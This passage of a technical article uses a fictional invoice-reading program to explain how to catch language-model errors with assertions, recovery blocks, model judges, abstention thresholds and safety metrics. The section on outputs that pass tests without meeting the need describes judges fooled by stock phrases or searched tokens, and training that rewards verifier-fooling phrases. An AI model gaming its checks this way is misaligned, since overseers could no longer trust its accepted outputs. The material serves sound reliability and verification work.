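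DSPy no longer supports either and points users to a module called Refine. DSPy's *Output Refinement* page describes Refine and a related module, BestOfN, which calls the model up to N times and scores each output. If no output reaches the required score, BestOfN still returns the highest-scoring one. A developer who wants an exception in that case has to test the returned output again.

Writing checks by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to generate them. *SPADE* (2024) proposes assertions based on the changes developers make to their prompts, since developers often add an instruction after noticing a mistake. Another approach infers rules from correct outputs. For example, a program might infer from a few hundred invoices that one supplier always bills in euros.

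A learned rule can be wrong. For example, a rule that a supplier never bills in dollars may have held only because the supplier hasn't done so yet. Dip and colleagues estimate a rule's false alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of correct examples on which the rule has held. Their system withholds a result only if this estimate is at most 1%, so a rule needs at least 98 examples before it can block a result. Until then, the rule only adds a warning.

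Learned rules did badly in the counting experiment. Outcome Monitors, which learns its rules from clean runs, raised an alarm in 3.5% of runs with a wrong count and 6.2% of runs without a fault. A plausible wrong count has the same type and range as a right one, so rules about what normal results look like are unlikely to catch it. These rules are more useful for catching missing fields or impossible dates.

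### Breaking the system to test the checks

A check that never fails may mean that everything is fine or that the check doesn't work. Wu, whose assistant had run 67 empty checks for months, therefore required a deliberate break to test every new one. For the invoice reader, the procedure would be:

1. Take a correct record and confirm that it passes.
2. Change one thing that a check should detect, such as the total.
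3. Confirm that the check raises an exception and that no payment goes out.
4. Restore the record and repeat for the next check.
5. Disconnect the supplier register and confirm that the program stops instead of treating the supplier as registered.

The last step covers checks that can't run. In Wu's system, a summary counted the checks that had reported a violation but not those that had crashed, so it showed that all invariants held even though many checks had crashed. A similar error occurred during the 60-day backup failure. The operating system blocked diagnostic tools from reading the disk, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal. A check therefore needs a third result besides pass and fail, "could not run", which the program should not count as a pass.

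Deliberately breaking the code exposed other useless checks. Some searched the code for forbidden text and found it in their own source. Other tests used inputs built on the same wrong assumption as the program. One set of 12 tests passed on headings in a format the real program never produced, while users received three messages instead of four.

Assertions and invariants test only for problems that someone has thought of. In Wu's audit, the existing checks would not have fully prevented any of the first 15 incidents, and would have given partial warning of two. For 12 of the 15, no check had ever covered that kind of failure.

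The operators judged that, for 13 of the 15 incidents, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of future failures of the same kind. This figure is an estimate, not a count of repeats that the checks actually stopped. Wu also ran 16 sabotage scenarios on the system, 10 based on past incidents and 6 on suspected gaps. The checks eventually caught all 16, but only after the first attempts revealed gaps and the operators added more checks.

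How widely a check applies also matters. The operators fixed a missing import (a line that loads code a program needs) in one script, and two days later an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. They later wrote programs that scan the whole codebase for known mistakes. None of the mistakes covered by those scans had recurred by the end of the study, although that record covers only a few weeks of one system.

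## Testing outputs before accepting them: recovery blocks

With the three assertions, the invoice program detects 40 of its 60 failures, but it has no payment record for those 40 invoices. A recovery block lets the program discard a rejected result and get another one by a different method.

Brian Randell and his group at Newcastle University developed recovery blocks in the early 1970s. Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975, reprinted 1978) presents them mainly as a way to tolerate design faults left in software, rather than occasional hardware malfunctions.

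### How a recovery block works

The program goes through these steps:

1. Save the current state.
2. Run the primary, the method that normally does the job.
3. Apply the acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result passes, keep it and continue with the rest of the program.
5. If it fails, restore the saved state, run the next alternate and go back to step 3.
6. If no alternates are left, raise an error.

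A timeout or an exception inside the primary has the same effect as a failed test. In the notation of Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, lightly adapted, the invoice reader's recovery block looks like this:

```
ensure   the record matches the purchase order
by       the model reads the invoice
else by  a template program reads the invoice
else by  a clerk types in the record
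else     error
```

The template program is ordinary code that looks for each field at a fixed place on the page. Suppose it treats full stops as decimal points, like the company's program for electronic invoices. The Nordwind invoice for 1.250 euros, which passed all three assertions, then goes through the block as follows:

| Method | Amount in the record | Amount on the order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
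| Model | 1.25 | 1,250 | Rejected; the program deletes the draft record |
| Template program | 1.25 | 1,250 | Rejected; the program deletes the draft record |
| Clerk | 1,250 | 1,250 | Accepted; the payment goes out |

Deleting the draft restores the state here. In general, copying everything at the start would be slow, so Melliar-Smith describes a cache that saves each variable just before the program first changes it. The cache can't reverse a bank payment, so the test has to run before the payment.

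The same test applies to every method's output, including the clerk's. If the supplier has raised its price since the order, the clerk's correct record fails too, and the block ends in an error that someone in purchasing has to sort out. An invoice with no order should go straight to a person, because the test can't run.

In the running example, the order match catches 10 of the 20 wrong records that the assertions missed (fictional figures, as before). Some of the 10 it misses have a wrong bank account, which the order doesn't list. Others are for invoices with a deposit. A record for 1,250 euros matches the order even if the company has already paid 300 of it.

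An alternate can be existing software. Melliar-Smith suggests keeping an older, thoroughly tested version as the alternate when an improved version becomes the primary. A company could do this when it moves to a new model, but the old model would run only if the test detected the new one's mistakes.

### What share of accepted outputs is wrong

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong before the test, c the share of wrong outputs that the test rejects, and a the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Wrong outputs that pass make up p(1 − c) of the total, and correct outputs that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − a). The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore:

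p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

For the invoice reader, treat the assertions and the order match as a single test. Together they catch 40 of the 50 wrong records, so c is 80%. Take p as 5%, and suppose that a is also 5%. For every 1,000 records, the averages are:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Correct | 902.5 | 47.5 |

The share is 10 / 912.5, or 1.1%, down from 5% without a test. The false alarm rate barely affects this result, since the share would be 1.0% with no false alarms. False alarms do add to the workload, though, because more than half of the rejected records were correct.

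The company can estimate a from its log of rejections, because a clerk eventually looks at the rejected invoices. Estimating c is harder because wrong records that pass don't appear in the log, so someone has to check a sample of the accepted ones.

### When the alternates fail on the same inputs

The 1.1% applies to the primary's results. The rejected invoices then go to the template program, and they aren't a random selection. A smudged scan or an unusual layout that confused the model may confuse other software too. The outcome depends on how similar the two methods' mistakes are:

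| Template program's results on the 87.5 rejected invoices | Wrong records accepted in total | Share of accepted records | Invoices left for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 5%, as on any other invoice | 10.9 | 1.1% | 8 |
| Wrong on the same 40, with new wrong values | 18 | 1.9% | 34 |
| Identical to the model's results | 10 | 1.1% | 88 |

(The upper two rows assume that the test has the same rates c and a for each new record.)

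The middle row shows the dangerous case. The template program now produces wrong records for 46% of the invoices that reach it, and each is another error the test could miss. Of the records accepted at this stage, 15% are wrong. The case in the bottom row is safer because a fixed rule rejects the same value every time, but the template program then contributes nothing.

Calling the model again can be worse. If it misreads an invoice differently on every attempt and the test catches 80% of the misreadings, a wrong record passes the test within three attempts 49% of the time and within ten attempts 89% of the time. A program should therefore make few attempts before it asks a person.

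Melliar-Smith's analysis favours improving the test over adding more alternates. He writes f for the chance that a piece of code produces an error and g for the chance that the test misses it. When errors are rare and independent, undetected errors occur at a rate of about g × f. This approximation does not depend on the number of methods, as long as there are at least two, because the alternates seldom run.

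The same analysis covers recovery blocks inside other recovery blocks. If one block contains M inner blocks, its test also has to catch the errors they let through. Nesting improves reliability only if g × M is below 1, so if the test misses 20% of errors (g = 0.2), the block can contain at most four inner blocks before nesting stops helping.

He then adds faults that affect both the test and all the alternates, such as a mistake in the specification. Recovery blocks don't protect against these. Suppose 1 percentage point of the invoice reader's 5% error rate comes from such a shared fault, for instance a wrong rule about deposits. The rate of undetected errors is then about 0.2 × 4% + 1% = 1.8%, instead of 1%.

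Melliar-Smith expected shared faults to dominate in well-tested software, because testing mostly removes faults that aren't shared. He concluded that recovery blocks alone couldn't meet the reliability requirements of flight control, although they should substantially help new and little-tested programs. He also warned that his model is useful for comparing designs but not for predicting a program's actual reliability.

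### The naval command system

In the early 1980s, Newcastle University tested recovery blocks on a realistic program, a naval command and control system run through various simulated battle scenarios. The recovery blocks averted 74% of the potential failures and added about 60% to the development cost (Anderson, Barrett and colleagues, *Software Fault Tolerance*, 1985).

This is good evidence that recovery blocks can work in a realistic system with real programming faults. It doesn't show whether they were the best use of the money, which would require a comparison with a single version given the same extra 60% in spending. The 74% also depends on the quality of that system's tests and alternates, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

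### Kinds of acceptance test

An acceptance test doesn't have to prove that a result is correct. Melliar-Smith left its strictness to the designer, but regretted the tendency to use weak tests to save computing time. He thought it was optimistic to suggest that a test should take only 10% as much computing time as the main calculation. He thought that in general the two might take about the same amount.

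| Kind of test | What it needs | What a pass shows | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable test | An output that a computer can run | The output worked on the inputs tried | Code with a security hole that no test input reaches |
| Comparison with a trusted source | An independent record | The compared fields agree | An error in a field that the record lacks |
| Result checker | A mathematical definition of the right answer | The output is right, up to a known chance of error | Any wrong output, but only with that small chance |
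| Model as judge | The output, and preferably the source | Another model found no problem | A mistake that the judge would also make |

Executable tests suit code, though all 170 silent failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed had passed their tests. The purchase order is a useful trusted source because the company wrote it before the invoice arrived. Code can also check part of an output, as the assertions do.

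A test should check that the program made the wanted change and, as Melliar-Smith requires, changed nothing else. If an agent writes the right payment record but also edits the supplier's bank details, a test that reads only the record will pass.

### Result checkers

Melliar-Smith's example of a recovery block for sorting a list shows how a quick test can accept a wrong result. The test checks that the result is in order and has the same sum as the original list. To save time, it doesn't check that the items are the same. If the input is 3, 1, 2 and a faulty program returns 2, 2, 2, the result passes.

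Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan set a higher standard in the late 1980s with their definition of a result checker. The checker receives an input and a program's output on it, and may run the program on other inputs. If the output is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. Users can make the chance of a mistake as small as they want by repeating the check.

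A matrix check that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s is the standard example. Suppose a program claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and rejects C if they differ. Here is a small case:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 52 instead of 50.
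- With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 52), so the checker rejects C.
- With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and the wrong matrix passes.

Of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error, so a single round catches it half the time. A round catches any wrong C at least that often. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong. Once the other numbers in r are fixed, at most one of the two choices for the j-th number can hide the error in row i. A wrong matrix passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, schoolbook multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while each round of checking takes about 3 million basic steps.

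The bound holds whether the error came from a hardware fault, a bug or a language model that made up the matrix, because the checker picks r at random after it has the output.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a person who questions a model about a claim. The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q after each passed check, where q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes that check. This limit must allow for the person's own mistakes. The person rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it once the value reaches 1/δ. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. For a δ of 1%, the person needs seven passed checks if q is 0.5, and 21 if q is 0.8.

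There is no trustworthy value of q for invoices, because nobody can prove how often a misread amount will go unnoticed when the page is checked again. The choice for this part of the job is therefore between a trusted source, a person and a second model.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a model that checks whether another model's output is correct for a given input. It's easy to set up and works on almost any task, but it can have high rates of both accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones.

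*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such verifiers, gives figures for mathematical problems. One general language model had 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (correct answers rejected). A specialised model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Treating all of these as rates and putting them into the formula, again with p = 5%, gives:

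| Test | Wrong outputs missed | False alarms | Wrong among accepted | Rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checks (fictional) | 20% | 5% | 1.1% | 88 |
| General model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 2.1% | 187 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.2% | 421 |

The general model more than halves the share of wrong outputs, but 154 of its 187 rejections are false alarms. AceMath's row looks excellent if a person can handle 421 rejections, but the researchers made the wrong answers it was tested on by corrupting text. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a judge should instead be tested on the generating model's own mistakes, because a judge that is excellent at spotting random errors can still miss the ones that model tends to make.

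Judges more often err by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best three made 60 to 65% of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that general models lose about 20 points of accuracy as judges on hard items. A recovery block sends these hard items to its alternates, so c is probably lower for an alternate's output than for the primary's.

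Judges also share mistakes with the models they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marked a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They measured how much more accurate the answers accepted by a judge were than all of the solver's answers. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger with a judge from the same family, and largest with a judge from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

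Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs but only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The models they tested had at most 72 billion parameters, so the exact gains may not carry over to today's largest models. A judge from another model family is still the sensible default.

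Judges from different families can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge on grading against written criteria. Even at high effort settings, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such judge. Some of these may not be errors, since the human graders who supplied the reference answers sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

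Shared mistakes also limit what a company gains by running a judge repeatedly. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong records on average. If each verdict were independent, only 0.8% of wrong records would pass three rounds. But suppose one wrong record in ten always passes because the judge misreads it in the same way, and the others each have an 11% chance of passing each round. The average is still about 20%, but now about 10% of wrong records pass all three rounds, and further rounds hardly help.

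Panels of different judges have a milder version of this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, the ten are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges, which matches the paper's estimate. Voting among models that do the task themselves raises similar questions.

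Giving the judge better evidence can help more than adding judges. In Dip and colleagues' counting experiment, a judge that blocked suspect results was nearly useless until it received the results of the extra queries.

### Outputs that pass the test without meeting the need

A recovery block keeps trying alternatives until an output passes its acceptance test, so it selects for outputs that pass. If the test is weak, some of them will pass for reasons unrelated to correctness.

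*Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol, or a stock phrase of the sort that opens a worked solution, was enough to make judges accept wrong answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of wrong answers in this case, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are older models, and although the stronger two did much better, the review adds that larger judges aren't reliably safer. Other researchers searched a judge's own likely outputs for tokens that would fool it, and pushed acceptance of wrong answers above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review calls this an upper bound. With more realistic additions, the rate was 27.5 to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

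Such outputs can also appear when nobody is trying to fool the judge. A common training method rewards a model whenever a verifier accepts its answer. If a meaningless opening phrase earns the reward, training makes that phrase more common. Engineers can cause the same problem more slowly by rewriting a prompt until fewer outputs fail, without checking whether more of them are correct.

The invoice reader could easily fail this way. Suppose an engineer wants fewer rejections and adds the purchase order to the model's prompt. The model can now copy 1,250 from the order without reading the invoice. Nearly every record passes, including those for invoices where the supplier charged the wrong amount. A retry message such as "the amount should be 1,250" has the same effect.

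In Melliar-Smith's design, restoring the state also hides all evidence of the failed test from the next alternate. For the invoice reader, this means keeping the order out of the prompt and any retry message, so that a match still shows that the model read the amount from the page.

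## Letting the model abstain

With the assertions and the order match in place, 10 wrong records in every 1,000 invoices still get through (fictional figures, as before), but the model may have been unsure when it wrote some of them. A model can abstain by giving a response that the calling program recognises as declining to answer, such as the value for doubt in a schema. The invoice then goes to a person.

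Abstention is meant to make the component fail-stop by withholding output that is likely to be wrong. A fail-stop processor halts because something has detected a failure, but an abstaining model can only predict that it may be failing, so how well abstention works depends on how good the prediction is.

### Fewer errors for fewer answers

The prediction usually takes the form of a confidence score, a number that should be higher for outputs that are more likely to be right. The program uses an output only if its score exceeds a threshold. Two figures describe the result. The answer rate is the share of inputs that the model answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

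selective risk = wrong answers / (wrong answers + correct answers)

On average, 912.5 of the invoice reader's records pass the checks. The table shows what various thresholds do to them (the numbers are fictional).

| Threshold | Records sent to a person | Wrong records among them | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.1% |
| 0.90 | 15 | 2 | 98.4% | 0.9% |
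| 0.98 | 50 | 4 | 94.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 130 | 5 | 85.8% | 0.6% |

Each row is one point on a curve that the component moves along as the threshold changes. If the score were unrelated to correctness, abstaining more often would lower the answer rate but leave the risk at 1.1%. A score that perfectly separated right records from wrong ones would remove all 10 errors by sending only those 10 records to a person. Researchers call a model that can abstain a selective classifier, a term that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) takes from a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener.

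### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold in 1970. Let p be the probability that a record is right, e the cost of a wrong payment and r the cost of a review. Using the record costs (1 − p) × e on average, and abstaining costs r. Using it is cheaper if:

(1 − p) × e < r, or p > 1 − r/e

If a review costs $2 and a wrong payment $100, the threshold is 1 − 2/100 = 0.98.

The table shows the same result. Reviews and wrong payments together cost $1,000 with no threshold, $830 at 0.90, $700 at 0.98 and $760 at 0.99. Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 80 reviews, which cost $160, and prevents one wrong payment of $100. The company therefore chooses 0.98 and sends 50 more records to a person. Four of them are wrong and 46 are correct, and 6 silent failures remain.

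This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer overlooks one wrong record in five, reviewing a wrong record prevents, on average, only $80 of the $100 loss, and the threshold drops to 1 − 2/80 = 0.975.

The costs can also differ between inputs, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this in its version of the rule. A large payment should need more confidence than a small one. But if the program takes the size of the payment from the model's record, misreading 1,250 as 1.25 lowers the confidence threshold for the record that needs review. It is safer to use the amount on the purchase order.

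Chow's rule is optimal only if p is known exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The actual requirement is slightly weaker, because the program only has to determine which side of the threshold p is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. For the invoice reader, that still means distinguishing a 97% chance of being right from a 99% chance.

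### Where the score comes from

The score that takes the least compute is the product of the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. It can be too low when the model splits its probability between equivalent answers, such as "1250" and "1,250.00". A schema's mask can also inflate it, so the program should record the probabilities before masking.

A more basic question is whether the score is calibrated, meaning that 98% of records scored 0.98 are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They expect the later training that turns the model into an assistant to spoil this calibration.

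The program can also ask the model how sure it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies which found that stated confidence works poorly and doesn't carry over well to new tasks, though others improved it with extra training or a suitable prompt. A model may also state low confidence and answer anyway, as the agents in Dip and colleagues' counting experiment often did, so ordinary code should compare the score with the threshold.

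Both scores fail on the Nordwind invoice if the model has firmly learned to read a full stop as a decimal point, because "1.25" then gets both a high probability and a high stated confidence.

A third method runs the model more than once and abstains if the answers differ. Kalai and colleagues tried this with two answers to each of 4,326 factual questions. The same model then judged whether the two answers were consistent. Subtracting their published scores gives the share of wrong answers:

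| Model | Correct, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Correct, with agreement check | Wrong, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers but also 7 to 13 points of correct ones. Unless the judge misjudged them, the remaining errors are mostly cases where the model gave two wrong answers that were compatible with each other. For Claude Opus 4.5, the check removed only a third of the errors, perhaps because the model declined a third of the questions even without the check and so had already left out many of its wilder guesses.

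Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined the idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the answers spread over the groups. This semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the model reads an invoice ten times and gets the correct figure, 1,250, six times and 1.25 four times. The entropy is 0.67, which is a clear warning. If it gets 1.25 all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct readings.

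The method suits confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as arbitrary answers that often contradict one another when the model repeats the task. It can't detect a mistake that the model makes the same way each time.

The last source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the answer will be right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. A probe could use this information if the company has access to the activations, which commercial services rarely give. But if the activations show no sign of doubt when the model misreads 1.250, the probe has no doubt to detect. It might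 still learn to recognise that particular misreading from labelled examples, but only if somebody already knows about it.

Training can make such stable mistakes more common. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined 39 questions for which the true answer was available to the model. At first the model chose the truth 27 times and its own hallucination 8 times. By the first epoch, or pass through the training data, it chose the truth 15 times and the hallucination 14 times. The memorised hallucinations persisted when the researchers gave the models the option to abstain.

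### Thresholds with a guarantee

Since a score of 0.98 may not mean a 98% chance of being right, the company has to set the threshold from data. Conformal methods do this with a mathematical guarantee, and Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied them to language models. A common version works like this:

1. Draw n past inputs at random and establish the right answers by hand.
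2. Run the model on them and record each output and its score.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong outputs that score above it. Call this number w.
4. Pick the lowest threshold for which (w + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the error rate that the company will accept.

With 499 invoices and an α of 1%, w can be at most 4. The chance that the component returns a wrong record for the next invoice is then at most 1%, averaged over the possible samples. This holds for any model and any score.

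The guarantee is weaker than a 1% error rate among the model's answers, because the 1% is a share of all invoices, including those on which the model abstains. If the model answers only half of them, up to 2% of its answers can be wrong. A component that always abstains also meets the guarantee. The guarantee therefore holds even with a bad score, but the model answers fewer invoices. If the model's wrong records have the highest scores, the threshold has to rise until almost nothing passes.

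In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' experiments, the error rate stayed within the bound on several sets of factual questions. Their method abstained less than methods based on token probabilities on a set with long answers, and the methods performed similarly on short answers.

The guarantee also holds only if the test inputs resemble the ones in use. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) requires a calibration set drawn from the true data distribution. Suppose 2 of the 499 invoices use a full stop as the thousands separator, and the model confidently misreads both. The threshold can still satisfy the 1% limit. Then the company opens a German office, and such invoices rise to 10% of the total. The error rate is now about 10%, but the threshold hasn't changed and no program reports a problem. Recalibrating every month would help, but the first invoices in a new layout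 arrive before the company has any labelled examples of it.

### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with even a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks surveyed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

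When models can abstain, ranking them by accuracy can give the opposite order from ranking them by error rate. On the factual questions from the agreement experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0, and an error −t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p exceeds t. This applies Chow's rule to exam scoring. For the invoice reader's threshold of 0.98, the penalty is 49 points. The dollar amounts have the same ratio, since a correct record saves a $2 review and a wrong one costs $98 more than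 a review would have.

Telling models the penalty for an error isn't enough to make them abstain when they should. With a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models in the table scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Telling the invoice reader to answer only when it is 98% sure probably won't make it apply that threshold.

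Other research supports the general argument but adds causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people whose ratings help train models often prefer confident answers, so new benchmarks alone would not remove all the pressure to answer confidently. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive training stages of the Tülu 3 models and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

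Rewarding abstention may produce models that decline too much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. A penalty for errors discourages some of this excess abstention, because a correct answer still earns more than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that behaves well with stated penalties may still guess without them.

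### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Bigger models were hardly better at abstaining, including among four Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which their developers had built them. This happened even in mathematics, where the researchers had deleted the facts needed to solve the problem. The models often invented the missing facts. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. (Another model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.)

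Written reasoning made Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricate less, but that experiment didn't change the models' training. *HalluWorld* (2026) suggests how both findings could be true. In its tests on computer terminals, reasoning models hallucinated in 5.9 to 21.0% of cases and standard models in 26.3 to 56.5%, partly because the reasoning models could write far more text. Yet most models did worst at recognising what they couldn't know. Kimi-K2.6, released in 2026, hallucinated on 73.1% of those questions.

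In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. The form of the question can also matter. In *PhantomBench*, models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what an invented concept meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The invoice program could ask whether the page shows a bank account before asking for the number.

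The newest figures on the strongest models come from a benchmark that *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced to reward abstention over wrong guesses. Models answer its factual questions from memory. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. The table combines an April 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with the October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The wrong-answer figures, Gemini's correct share and most of the hallucination rates are calculated from the published scores.

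| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Fable answers more questions correctly than any other model on the list, but on the rest it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but makes less than a quarter as many errors. For a component whose errors cost 50 times as much as a review, Carbon is the better choice.

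The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In a September copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in v1.1, at 4%, but it is outside the top three on net score, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right.

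Models have improved quickly on the benchmark. When it appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score rose to 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. It reached 54 in v1.1, even though that edition removed questions that had become too easy.

The invoice reader works from the page itself, so these rates don't predict its errors. But models can still make errors when they have access to a source. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test with multi-turn conversations. On its research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but in 29.5% of cases the content still didn't match the source.

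### Why an abstaining model isn't fail-stop

With the threshold at 0.98, 54 of the invoice reader's 60 failures are loud and 6 are silent. Even a fail-stop system may have a few failures that aren't halts, so a company that can tolerate six wrong payments per 1,000 invoices might consider this good enough.

Abstention still puts no firm upper limit on how many wrong answers get through. Schneider's construction relies on separate processors to expose a failure, whereas an abstaining model supplies both the answer and the evidence about whether to trust it. If the model misreads its input, both can be wrong, and asking the same model again may repeat the misreading.

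Unlike a halted processor, an abstaining model goes on to answer the next request. If Nordwind changes its invoice layout, the model may abstain on the first invoice and confidently misread the next three. The program can imitate a halt by counting abstentions for each supplier and holding all of that supplier's invoices once the count rises. This works only if the model abstains on some of the invoices. If it confidently misreads every one, the company needs evidence from outside the model to find the error.

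## Calculating what share of failures the checks catch

The company now has three sets of checks on its invoice reader. In every 1,000 invoices, the assertions catch 30 of the 50 wrong records, the order match catches another 10, and the confidence threshold catches another 4. These figures, and all later ones for the invoice reader, are fictional. Engineers who build safety systems for oil platforms and factories have standard measures for results like these, though one has a well-known flaw.

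### Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction

The measures come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) explains how the standard classifies failures. A dangerous failure stops the system from doing its safety job when needed. A safe failure doesn't, and usually causes a false alarm or an unnecessary shutdown. Dangerous failures count as detected if the system's automatic tests reveal them, and as undetected if they stay hidden until a periodic inspection.

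Let S, DD and DU be the rates of safe, dangerous detected and dangerous undetected failures. Then:

diagnostic coverage = DD / (DD + DU)

safe failure fraction = (S + DD) / (S + DD + DU)

For the invoice reader, the 50 wrong records are the dangerous failures, because each would cause a wrong payment. The 10 loud failures are safe, because no payment goes out.

| Checks in place | Silent failures left | Diagnostic coverage | Safe failure fraction |
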